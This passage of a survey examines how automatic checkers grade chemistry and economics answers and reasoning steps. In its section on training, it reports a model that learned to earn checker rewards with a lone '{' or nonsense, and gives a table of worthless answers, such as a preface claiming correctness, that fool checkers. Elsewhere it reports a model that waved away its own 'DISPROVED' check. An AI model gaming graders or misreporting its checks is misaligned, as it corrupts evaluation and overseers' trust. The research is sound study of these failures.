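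Graders also have to decide how much credit to give a partly correct solution. According to *ScienceArena*, chemistry experts gave no credit for naming the right family of reactions if the final structure was wrong. They often gave none for vague descriptions that contained relevant terms, because the descriptions didn't identify one specific molecule. A rubric that awards points for relevant terms would give more credit than the chemists did. Physics graders sometimes gave GPT-5 credit for describing a figure it couldn't draw, if the description was unambiguous.

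### Testing the chemistry of each step

A program can test some chemical steps without a worked solution. In the water problem, checking the mass of each element separately would catch the wrong answer of 10 g, because 10 g of water contains 8.9 g of oxygen and only 8 g was available. Comparing only the total mass before and after would miss the mistake, since 2 g of hydrogen and 8 g of oxygen also add up to 10 g.

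Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, built a benchmark of 5,620 chemistry questions around tests of this kind. Because free prose is hard to test, models have to fill in a template. Each step has a name, a short reason and a structured output, such as a ring count or a molecule in SMILES, and the program tests only the structured outputs. It checks a response in three layers:

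- whether the final answer is correct
- whether the response follows the template, with every step present and in the right format
- whether the steps are chemically correct

The third layer has two parts. The first uses rules to check, without a reference, that the SMILES describes a possible molecule, that atoms and charges balance, and that counts agree with RDKit's. The second compares the steps with a reference trace, for example to see whether the model named the same type of reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote candidate reference traces after seeing the correct answers, and the researchers kept those that passed the other checks. The researchers use no reference traces for open-ended tasks, such as making a molecule more soluble.

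The eight models followed the template almost perfectly, averaging at least 97% in every family of tasks. Their steps did much worse. The table gives averages over the eight models for three tasks:

| Task | Final answer correct | Passed every rule | Matched the whole reference trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two SMILES strings show the same molecule | 87% | 30% | 30% |
| Delete a group from a molecule | 89% | 66% | 61% |
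| Rank three sets of reaction conditions by yield | 35% | 99% | 12% |

In the first task, at least 57% of responses combined a correct answer with a step that didn't match the reference. Some of these answers must be lucky, because the question has only two possible answers. In other cases, the model may have written a correct molecule in a different form from the reference. The model must write the canonical SMILES of both molecules, and the program compares them with RDKit's. A chemist can see that CCO and OCC are both ethanol without knowing which one RDKit uses. Unless the program converts the model's string first, it would mark a correct but differently ordered string as a failed step.

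The second task raises a similar doubt. Its most common failures included miscounts of rings and atoms. These are real errors, but a model doesn't need the count to remove the right group and draw the right product.

In the third task, nearly every response passed the rules, yet the models picked the best conditions only 35% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. The rules can test very little here, because a well-formed ranking can still be a guess.

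Guo and colleagues also describe a response in which Qwen3.5 Plus gave the correct reaction product but a different reaction type from the reference. Chemists can classify some reactions as more than one type, so such a mismatch is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than an unbalanced equation.

The template changes how models perform. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 63.7% of the questions about matching SMILES strings when it responded freely, and 86.3% when it used the template. Scores for templated steps may therefore be weak evidence of the reasoning behind an ordinary response.

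#### How often chemists agree with the program

To validate their reference traces, Guo and colleagues asked three chemists to judge the steps in 300 traces as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and used the majority judgment where the chemists differed. The program agreed with the majority on 87.4% of steps, while the chemists agreed with one another on 90.1%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 for the program and 0.79 between chemists.

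The gap between the program and the chemists is larger than those figures suggest, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with an individual. If the chemists rarely chose "ambiguous", a pairwise agreement of 90.1% means that each chemist agreed with the majority about 95% of the time, partly because their own vote counted towards it. Errors also build up over a trace. If the program judges each step correctly 87.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every step of a five-step trace correctly only 51% of the time.

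The disagreements were concentrated in three tasks that allow several valid paths: improving molecules, ranking reaction conditions, and retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to its starting materials). Guo and colleagues therefore treat a mismatch with a reference trace as disagreement with the benchmark, not as proof of a mistake, and want future versions to accept more than one path. The program is probably more reliable than the average suggests for steps with only one possible result, such as balancing atoms.

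### Using a model to judge the steps

Language models can judge steps that no simple rule covers. Nusrat gave the 12 models a colleague's worksheet, which was either correct or contained one planted error, and asked whether it was right. In a second version, the models saw only the colleague's result. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both versions and raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct calculations. But most of the errors were large, with 55% moving the result by more than 20%.

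Including the steps helped some of the weaker models. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged 39% of correct results when given only the number, but 5% when given the worksheet.

Missing steps were much harder for the weaker models to spot. One calculation works out how much radiation a machine must deliver to a tumour. The machine's output is known at 101.5 cm from the source, but the tumour is at 100 cm, where the beam is $(101.5/100)^2 = 1.03$ times as strong. The faulty worksheet left out this factor and gave 317 units instead of 307.7, although every line in it was consistent with the formulas as written.

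Nusrat gave six models 20 worksheets with this omission. The three strongest identified the missing correction every time. The other three each accepted between 16 and 18 worksheets. GPT-6 Luna accepted 16, although it had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. A line-by-line check of a derivation also misses omissions like this one, because it tests only the lines that are there.

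*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a judge model can assess an answer and its reasoning separately. One model writes a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and another decides whether the answer and explanation are both correct. A developer could run this test on chemistry or economics questions before relying on a judge.

#### Training a model to score steps

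*Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of scientific solutions. Its training data came from 17,818 solutions with 86,314 steps in chemistry, biology, physics and earth science. Many steps use a tool, such as RDKit or a web search.

The researchers labelled the steps automatically. If a step's code crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds, they labelled it wrong. For the remaining steps, they had a model continue the solution $K$ times from that point. They labelled the step correct if enough of the continuations reached the reference answer $a$:

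$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a] \ge \gamma$$

Here $a_k$ is the final answer of continuation $k$, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the required share.

These labels still depend on the final answer. In the water problem with 16 g of oxygen, continuations from "add the two masses" would reach 18 g, so the faulty step could get a good label. A correct step can also get a bad label. If ten steps remain and each is 97% reliable, only about 74% of continuations will succeed, which is too few if $\gamma$ is 0.8. A wrong reference answer would make the labels for the whole solution unreliable. Zhao and colleagues also had a language model examine the tool use in the continuations, which may have prevented some of these errors.

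They measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false acceptances and false rejections:

| Scorer | Chemistry steps that use tools | All steps that use tools | Steps without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Sci-PRM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Every scorer performed closer to random than to perfect on chemistry steps with tools. The test labels also came from the automatic procedure, so a high score would show agreement with that procedure rather than with chemists.

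The scorer has to judge code without running it, which is difficult. On questions about molecules and proteins, the untrained base model judged 51% of tool steps correctly. When it could run the code, its accuracy rose to 86%, but each check took 283 seconds on average, mostly because of slow external services. Sci-PRM reached 76% in under a second. That is a reasonable compromise during training, which may need millions of verdicts, but running the code would be better for a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

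Zhao and colleagues also used the scores to choose among several solutions by the same model. This raised a small model's accuracy on ChemBench from 60.1% to 66.2%, compared with 64.7% for a majority vote among eight solutions. Reinforcement learning with the step scores gave 68.9% on ChemBench, compared with 65.2% using a reward model trained only on final answers. Both comparisons measure final answers, so they show that the scores are useful but not that the steps got better.

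The rule for choosing a solution is also questionable. It adds up the step scores and subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each step. Before the penalty, ten steps that score 0.6 each add up to 6.0, while five steps that score 0.9 each add up to 4.5. The longer, weaker solution wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.3. Since one wrong step can invalidate a derivation, the lowest score would often be a better guide than the sum.

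### Translating steps into code or logic

Anyone can rerun a calculation written as a program, such as the stored solutions in AtmosCoder-Bench. Running the program rules out arithmetic slips but not a wrong method. For example, a program that adds 2 g of hydrogen and 8 g of oxygen to get 10 g of water runs without an error, although that much oxygen can form only 9 g of water.

Formal logic can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A common tool is Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of statements true. To prove a conclusion, the user enters the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no values make all of these statements true, the conclusion follows.

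Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained models to write such checks while they reason. One of their examples is an economics question: what happens to the price elasticity of demand as one moves northwest along a straight demand curve? With price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal one, northwest means a higher price and a lower quantity. For the line $P = a - bQ$, the elasticity without its sign is

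$$|\varepsilon| = \frac{1}{b} \cdot \frac{P}{Q}$$

On the demand line $P = 10 - Q$, consumers buy 4 units at a price of 6, where the elasticity is 1.5, and 2 units at a price of 8, where it is 4. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered that demand goes from elastic to inelastic, because it treated a move to the left as a fall in price.

The trained model used Z3 to search for two points on a demand curve with $P_2 > P_1$ and $Q_2 < Q_1$ but $P_2/Q_2 \le P_1/Q_1$. No such points exist, so elasticity always rises as price rises and quantity falls. This result holds for every downward-sloping straight line, which worked examples alone could not prove.

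Z3 can prove a wrong conclusion if the model mistranslates the problem. If the model had translated "northwest" as a lower price and a higher quantity, Z3 would have proved, correctly given that translation, that elasticity falls. Cao and colleagues write that the solver's feedback leads to the rejection of wrong translations because they are inconsistent, but a move down a demand curve is consistent, so Z3 cannot detect this error.

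The proof also falls slightly short of establishing the correct option, "from inelastic to elastic". Economists call demand elastic when its elasticity is above 1, so demand in the example above is elastic at both points, where elasticity is 1.5 and 4. The option is right only for the curve as a whole. The model addressed this separately by calculating elasticity at five points from one end of a curve to the other.

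#### Are four in ten steps really wrong?

Cao and colleagues report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in responses with correct final answers and 52.4% of the steps in responses with wrong ones. They conclude that models often reach correct answers without sound logic.

The 39.3% figure for correct responses is surprisingly high. If every step of a ten-step solution were necessary, and each had that chance of being wrong, fewer than one solution in a hundred would be free of errors. Yet all of these responses reached the right answer. Either many of the steps did not affect the answer, or many of the disproofs came from bad translations. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous or commonsense descriptions can cause translation errors and incorrect feedback.

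A correct disproof may also have no effect on a model's answer. In one mathematics problem, a model had to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10, but the model proposed 81. Its own check printed "DISPROVED", but the model then wrote that "upon closer inspection" the check had confirmed 81. The published reward formula has terms for format, tool use and the final answer but none for a disproved step, so a model that dismisses a disproof loses no reward if its final answer matches the key.

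A 7-billion-parameter model trained with formal checks averaged 49.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for one trained on the same data without them. Part of the gain probably comes from doing calculations in code, which the second model couldn't do.

### When people's own derivations fail

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examined why steps fail when checked. It used logic puzzles, not chemistry or economics problems, from P-FOLIO, a dataset in which people wrote out each step and cited the premises it relied on. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps into formal logic, and the Z3 solver tested whether each one followed from the cited premises.

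Only 202 of 386 derivations, or 52.3%, passed in full. The results for individual steps suggest that the people reasoned much better than that:

| Result of the check | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Follows only from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Human reasoning error | 21 |
| Translation error | 11 |
| Error in the dataset's own formal version | 7 |
| Total checked | 1,305 |

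Of the 230 steps that failed the first test, only 21 (9%) were reasoning errors. Most of the others cited too few premises. In one puzzle, the writer concluded that a German politician had belonged to two parliaments but cited only the premise about the parliaments, not the premise that he was a German politician. Similarly, a strict checker would reject a step that applies Raoult's law without stating "assume an ideal solution", though most teachers would accept it.

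In one of the real errors, a writer was told that a song was not both classical music and from the 12th century, and made the well-known mistake of concluding that it was neither. An economist would make the same mistake by reasoning that if two firms did not both raise their prices, neither did.

Ansari and Liza also looked for bad translations among the steps that passed. In a random sample of 50, they judged 46 faithful. Of the other four, three made a stronger claim than the original and one changed its meaning.

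The dataset's formal versions of the puzzles were less reliable. Of 763 puzzles with a definite answer and a readable formal version, 354 had formal premises that did not support the official answer. Ansari and Liza excluded these puzzles before testing any derivations.

These results make the 39.3% reported by Cao and colleagues harder to interpret. The two studies used different material and different tests, so we can't apply the 9% share of real errors to that figure. But a developer should have someone read a sample of the failed steps before treating a failed formal check as a failure of reasoning.

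### Formal proof in chemistry and economics

Proof assistants go further than Z3. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, the best-known proof assistant, verifies that a derivation follows from the axioms of mathematics, whereas computer algebra systems focus on calculation. In Lean, every assumption must appear in the theorem statement or an earlier definition.

*Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) applies this to the Langmuir model, which describes how gas molecules stick to a surface. At equilibrium, molecules land on empty sites as fast as they leave occupied ones. If $\theta$ is the share of sites occupied and $p$ the pressure, then

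$$k_a\,p\,(1-\theta) = k_d\,\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{k_a\,p}{k_d + k_a\,p}$$

where $k_a$ and $k_d$ are the rate constants for landing and leaving. The last step divides by $k_d + k_a p$, so a formal proof needs an assumption that this sum isn't zero. Textbooks rarely mention it, because rate constants are positive. The paper also proves that the surface is empty at zero pressure, and derives the BET equation, which extends the model to several layers of molecules. Chemists use that equation to estimate the surface area of porous materials.

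A proof of this kind shows that the formula follows from the model, but not that a real surface has identical sites, as the Langmuir model assumes. An exam answer that used the model for the wrong material could therefore pass every formal check.

In economics, *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an early Lean library for game theory, mechanism design (designing rules for auctions and markets) and social choice (the theory of voting and other collective decisions). The library is meant to provide reusable definitions and theorems, and later to add open problems and proofs from recent papers. Shared definitions help with checking because each translation of a concept into Lean could be wrong. If economists have already reviewed the library's definition of an equilibrium, an AI model that uses it is less likely to misstate the problem.

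*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) lists two other recent projects: LeanBET, which performs formally verified surface-area calculations, and a verified library of mathematical finance. It also cites the AI system AxiomProver, whose Lean proofs scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Finding the proof is therefore becoming less of an obstacle than stating the problem. Olympiad problems state all their assumptions, but ordinary chemistry and economics exercises leave many unstated, and someone has to supply these before Lean can check anything.

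## How often automatic checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but on science questions they can reject more than half of the correct ones. Model-based checkers accept many more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and a model in training can sometimes learn to produce wrong answers that they accept. In chemistry, the best small checkers agree with human graders on about 96% of ordinary responses, but on only 80% to 83% of responses chosen for being hard to judge. None of the human-labelled tests described here gives a separate figure for economics.

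### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

To test a checker, researchers collect responses from one or more models, ask people to mark whether each final answer matches the reference, and compare the checker's verdicts with the human ones. "Correct" here means matching the reference, so a wrong reference doesn't count against the checker.

Precision and recall describe a checker's performance better than accuracy, which is the share of its verdicts that agree with the human labels. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so a checker with 90% recall rejects 10% of correct answers.

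Precision depends on the model being graded as well as on the checker. If a share $c$ of the responses is correct, and the checker accepts a share $f$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of the correct ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,(1-m)}{c\,(1-m) + (1-c)\,f}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens when it grades 1,000 responses from a weak model and 1,000 from a strong one.

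| | Model right 10% of the time | Model right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90 | 720 |
| Correct answers rejected | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 855 | 190 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 91.0% |

About a third of the answers the checker accepts from the weak model are wrong, compared with 1.4% of those it accepts from the strong model. Yet the checker's accuracy is higher for the weak model, because most of that model's answers are wrong and the checker rejects most wrong answers. A program that rejected every answer would be 90% accurate on the weak model's responses.

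To know how far to trust a checker, a developer needs its false acceptance rate, its false rejection rate, and an estimate of how often the graded model is right. Many published tests give only the checker's accuracy.

### How the checkers reach a verdict

The simplest rule-based checkers only compare strings, while others, such as Math-Verify, also use symbolic algebra. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a program that tries string matching first and then picks a comparison to suit the type of answer.

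Small trained checkers are language models that developers have trained on examples of answers with verdicts. The best-known ones work in different ways:

- **General-Verifier** is the small checker that Ma and colleagues made for their web questions, which writes out a comparison before its verdict. They trained it on verdicts by Gemini 2.0.
- **xVerify** comes in sizes from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its developers trained it to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts, and it gives its verdict directly, without any reasoning. QCBench used it as its strict checker.
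- **CompassVerifier**, by Liu and colleagues, has up to 32 billion parameters. It can answer "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid", where "invalid" covers faulty questions, refusals and responses that break off.
- **SCI-Verifier** has 4 or 8 billion parameters. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained it to reason briefly about scientific answers, typically for a few hundred words, before deciding.

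Developers can also prompt a general model such as GPT-5 or o3 to compare the two answers. This needs no special training, but the wording of the prompt greatly affects accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their own prompt with one adapted from xVerify, the accuracy of one Qwen3 model on a set of hard cases fell from 88.7% to 75.4%. On another benchmark, the same change raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 70.3% to 78.1%.

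A checker also has to account for what the question asks for. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a simplified expression, where a mathematically equivalent answer should fail if the model hasn't simplified it. Similarly, if a chemistry question asks for a compound's systematic name, "acetone" should fail even if it identifies the right molecule.

### What the rules miss

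In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of three widely used rule-based checkers. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. They also tested the checkers on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that Ma and colleagues built from web pages and that includes chemistry and finance.

The table gives results for responses by one of the stronger models in the study, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

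| Checker | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science | Precision, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Math-Verify | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers to the general science questions, but the answers it accepted were almost always correct.

The labels look reliable enough to support a difference this large. Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses, including 200 from the general science set. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 overall and 0.91 for general science.

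A checker's recall can change from one test to another. Ma and colleagues sampled 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted and found that a checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, while General-Verifier accepted 78.7%. The questions came from the same web collection, but the responses and the judge were different. Models that write answers in sentences will lose more points to a rule-based checker than models that write a bare number. Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as the graded models got stronger. They attribute this to difficult questions that only strong models solve, with answers that the rules can't match.

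One remedy is to check answers with rules first and use a model to recheck only those the rules reject. This keeps the rules' acceptances, which are usually correct. On the hardest mathematics set, adding General-Verifier in this way raised recall from 88% to 98%, while precision fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%.

### A better test score and a worse training run

Huang and colleagues then tested whether a checker that does better on labelled responses is also better for training. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning in which its verdict had matched GPT-4o's. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the model's average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

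They used the fine-tuned checker, together with Math-Verify, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. At regular intervals, they also had GPT-4o grade the model's responses to 1,000 training questions. The two sets of rewards stayed close for about 450 training steps. Then the checker's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply. The model had learned to earn rewards by answering with a single character such as "{" or with a long string of nonsense.

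In a similar run on the general science questions, the rewards diverged after only about 200 steps. The trained model's best score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 35.9%, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% for a model trained with rules alone. These scores make it unlikely that GPT-4o had simply become too strict.

The fine-tuned checker failed because its test set didn't contain the kind of answers that the model later learned to write. A sample of ordinary answers would include few responses consisting of "{". During training, the model produces some unusual responses and learns to write more like the ones that earn a reward.

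To look for such weaknesses directly, Huang and colleagues tested checkers with deliberately worthless answers to 471 questions. The table shows how often each checker accepted three of the 13 types:

| Checker | Empty symbols, such as "{" | Nonsense text | A preface claiming the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
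| Fine-tuned 1.5-billion checker | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a general model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

xVerify was much harder to fool than the checkers that write out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer the reasoning before the checker reaches its verdict, whereas xVerify has no such step. They also used the 3-billion version in a training run, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

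The probe results don't fully explain the failed runs. The small checker accepted nonsense text about twice as often before fine-tuning as after, but the model trained with the untuned version never exploited this. Training with General-Verifier also went without trouble. Huang and colleagues think the 7-billion-parameter model may not have been capable enough to find the untuned checker's weakness. If so, a checker that worked in their training runs might still fail with today's much stronger models.

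### Chemistry answers graded by people

The most useful chemistry results come from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*. They collected university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and had one model, QwQ-32B, answer them. Two annotators labelled each response, and an independent reviewer examined their work. (Another benchmark, by Yan and colleagues, has the same name.)

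The chemistry instructions for annotators settle several of the equivalence problems in advance. Annotators accepted both "NaCl" and "sodium chloride", common as well as systematic names, and some variation in how a reaction equation is written. They marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but gave a different final answer.

Each checker in the table received the full response, not just the extracted answer, and could write up to about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy and recall are the published figures. The false acceptance rates and precision are estimates that assume 343 of the close to 1,000 chemistry responses were correct, a total that fits the published recall figures.

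| Checker | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Precision (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 96.3% | 96.5% | 4% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B, a general model | 92.6% | 95.9% | 9% | 85% |
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker | 80.7% | 86.3% | 22% | 67% |
| General-Verifier | 75.1% | 88.6% | 32% | 59% |

xVerify's result is good, but about one in fourteen of the answers it accepted was wrong. If it graded a model that was right only 10% of the time, and its error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of its acceptances would be wrong.

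General-Verifier's poor result may be due more to the set-up than to the checker. Ma and colleagues trained it to compare a short extracted answer with the reference. In this test, it was given a prompt written for xVerify and had to find the answer in responses that averaged 4,553 tokens.

Some of the published recall figures need care. Those for the smallest and largest versions of xVerify are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so the figures for the 8-billion version are the safest to use. Qwen2.5-32B's chemistry accuracy was about 85% whether it could write 8 tokens or 4,000, but its recall was 61.8% with the short limit and 96.5% with the long one. That works out at roughly 131 false rejections and 12 false acceptances with the short limit, and 12 false rejections and 134 false acceptances with the long one. These counts are so close to an exact reversal that someone may have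 mixed up the two kinds of error in one of the tables. The accuracy figures alone would not reveal either a mix-up or a real change in the errors.

Li and colleagues recommend using a general model first, because it recognises more correct answers, and then a specialised checker to remove the false acceptances. This amounts to accepting an answer only if both checkers do. Huang and colleagues combined their checkers the other way and accepted an answer if either did. The choice makes a large difference. Take two checkers that each accept 5% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, and assume that their errors are independent:

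| Rule for accepting an answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of acceptances that are wrong, if the model is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Either checker accepts | 9.75% | 1% | 47% |
| Both checkers accept | 0.25% | 19% | 3% |

Accepting any answer that passes either checker works well only if the first checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, as with the rules that Huang and colleagues used. Real checkers also make some of the same mistakes, so requiring both to accept an answer will usually remove fewer false acceptances than the table shows.

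### Hard cases in SCI-VerifyBench

Zheng and colleagues built a harder test, SCI-VerifyBench, which has 500 responses in each of five areas, including chemistry. In each area, 350 are real model responses, and the other 150 are answers that models rewrote in forms meant to be equivalent to the reference answer.

Five language models first judged the responses, and the researchers kept those on which the models' verdicts differed. At least two people then labelled each one. For the final test, the researchers used only responses that people had labelled the same way, and favoured those where the human labels differed from the models' verdicts.

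| Checker | Chemistry accuracy | Accuracy in all five areas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| SCI-Verifier, 4 billion parameters | 83.2% | 85.4% |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion | 82.0% | 76.9% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 81.6% | 78.0% |
| xVerify, 8 billion | 80.8% | 75.2% |
| SCI-Verifier, 8 billion | 80.6% | 86.3% |

The test leaves out easy cases, so these figures don't show how often checkers fail in ordinary use. The 8-billion-parameter version of xVerify made errors on 19% of the chemistry responses in this test but on about 4% in VerifyBench. The selection may also be unfair to general models. If the test favours responses on which language models and people disagreed, language models will do worse on it than on a random sample.

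In other respects the test is too easy. It includes only responses on which the human experts agreed, so it leaves out cases on which chemists would disagree. Liu and colleagues similarly removed numerical answers from VerifierBench, the test they built alongside CompassVerifier, when the acceptable error was unclear. Such cases cause trouble in chemistry calculations, for example when a response gives a pH of 4.97 and the reference is 4.74.

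The larger SCI-Verifier scored 2.6 points lower on chemistry than the smaller one. That is a difference of only 13 responses out of 500, which could be chance, but there is no sign that doubling the size helped. In Zheng and colleagues' results, gpt-oss-120b beat both versions on chemistry, although they write that SCI-Verifier outperforms open-source models in every discipline. GPT-5 beat the 8-billion version by 7.4 points, too large a gap to attribute to chance.

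A likely reason is that chemistry requires a different skill. Zheng and colleagues note that equivalence in mathematics and physics often depends on transformations such as factoring, while other subjects depend more on knowledge. Training a small model to reason about equivalence won't teach it that two unfamiliar names refer to the same compound. SCI-Verifier's overall lead may also be partly due to its training data, which was collected and labelled through the same process as the test data.

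#### The same checker in three papers

Later papers that use SCI-VerifyBench give different accuracy figures for the same checkers. For the 8-billion-parameter xVerify, Zheng and colleagues report 75.2%, *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.1%, and *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) lists 80.2%. For the largest CompassVerifier, the figures are 78.0%, 85.3% and 86.2%, in the same order.

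Chance can't explain an eight-point difference across 2,500 responses. The prompts, the form of the response given to the checker and whether the checker reasoned first probably all contributed. The difference changes the main comparison. The larger SCI-Verifier beats the largest CompassVerifier by 8.3 points in Zheng and colleagues' figures, but the two are level if the figure that Zhao, Shi and Shi list is used instead.

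### Tools and newer models

Many of the remaining errors are arithmetic. For example, if a chemistry response leaves a pressure as 0.0821 × 298 / 2 atm and the reference is 12.2 atm, the checker has to do the calculation before it can compare them. Feng and colleagues examined about 63,000 responses on which other model-based checkers had disagreed and found that miscalculation was the most common error.

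Feng and colleagues' own checker, CoSineVerifier, has 4 billion parameters and can run Python code or a unit converter. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy when using a tool from 76% to 90%. It scored 89.7% on SCI-VerifyBench, compared with 87.5% for o3, a much larger model that had no tools in this test. They give no separate figure for chemistry in their main results.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared o3 with Math-Verify on problems in mathematics, physics and engineering whose answers were objects such as formulas, sets and matrices. The researchers picked 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people judged each answer. They agreed with each other on 168 answers, and o3 was right on 94% of those.

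The sample contains only cases in which exactly one checker was right, so the 94% figure doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy. People judged 93 of the 168 answers not equivalent to the reference, and o3 was wrong in only ten cases overall, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. This challenges the idea that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer. The sample can't show how common such mistakes are, but they evidently do happen with complicated formulas.

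Strong models can also give inconsistent verdicts. While building a training set, Aggarwal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to compare pairs of answers. It sometimes marked A as equivalent to B and B as equivalent to C, but A as not equivalent to C. At least one of those verdicts must be wrong, so a developer can find errors of this kind without human labels.

#### Turning repeated errors into rules

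Zhao, Shi and Shi tested GPT-5.4-Mini, a newer model. On SCI-VerifyBench it scored 86.8% with the benchmark's standard prompt, compared with 60.3% for Math-Verify. They then tried to improve it by writing rules for the mistakes it kept making.

GPT-5.5 examined errors on a separate set of 5,000 labelled examples, grouped similar errors and wrote a rule for each group. Rules that a program could apply became code, and the rest became advice in the prompt. The researchers kept a piece of code only if it caused no new errors on the 5,000 examples. The code checks each answer first, and GPT-5.4-Mini judges whatever the code can't decide.

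Many checkers ignore capitalization. This is harmless when comparing "Yes" with "yes", but it makes the genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr count as the same answer, although they describe different plants. In chemistry, it would confuse Co (cobalt) with CO (carbon monoxide).

The code decided 36% of the SCI-VerifyBench cases without contradicting any human label, and accuracy rose to 89.9%. The published results give one figure for the whole benchmark, so they don't show whether accuracy improved in chemistry.

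Zhao, Shi and Shi also examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between their checker and the human labels across all their tests. They attributed 53 to faulty labels or ambiguous cases and 27 to the checker. If the same proportion held on SCI-VerifyBench, the checker's true error rate there would be about 3% rather than 10%. That estimate is generous because the researchers were judging their own system, and the 80 cases may not be typical. Still, once a checker agrees with 90% of the labels, researchers need to check the labels before they can tell which checker is better.

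### The missing test for economics

Li and colleagues cover four subjects, and Zheng and colleagues cover the same four plus general questions. Liu and colleagues group their test questions into knowledge, mathematics, science and general reasoning. None of these tests has an economics category.

The closest thing to an economics result is a chart by Ma and colleagues of how often General-Verifier and a rule-based checker agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash in each subject. The gap between the two checkers was narrower in economics than in physics or engineering. They attribute this to economics questions more often having structured answers, such as multiple choice.

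General-Verifier had an advantage in that comparison because the judge was Gemini, whose verdicts had also trained General-Verifier. The chart includes only answers that Gemini accepted, so it can't show how often either checker accepts a wrong answer. It also gives little evidence about the harder kinds of economics answer. A checker that can match option letters may still accept $1/p^2$ as a consumer's demand when the full answer depends on income.

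An economist could test a checker properly in about 31 hours by labelling 920 responses at two minutes each. About 460 of these would need to be wrong answers to measure a false acceptance rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. A similar number of correct answers would measure a false rejection rate of 10% to within three points. The sample should include formulas with conditions, elasticities with different signs and answers in sentences, because a checker's record on multiple-choice questions is a very poor guide to its accuracy on those.

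## What checking errors do to training

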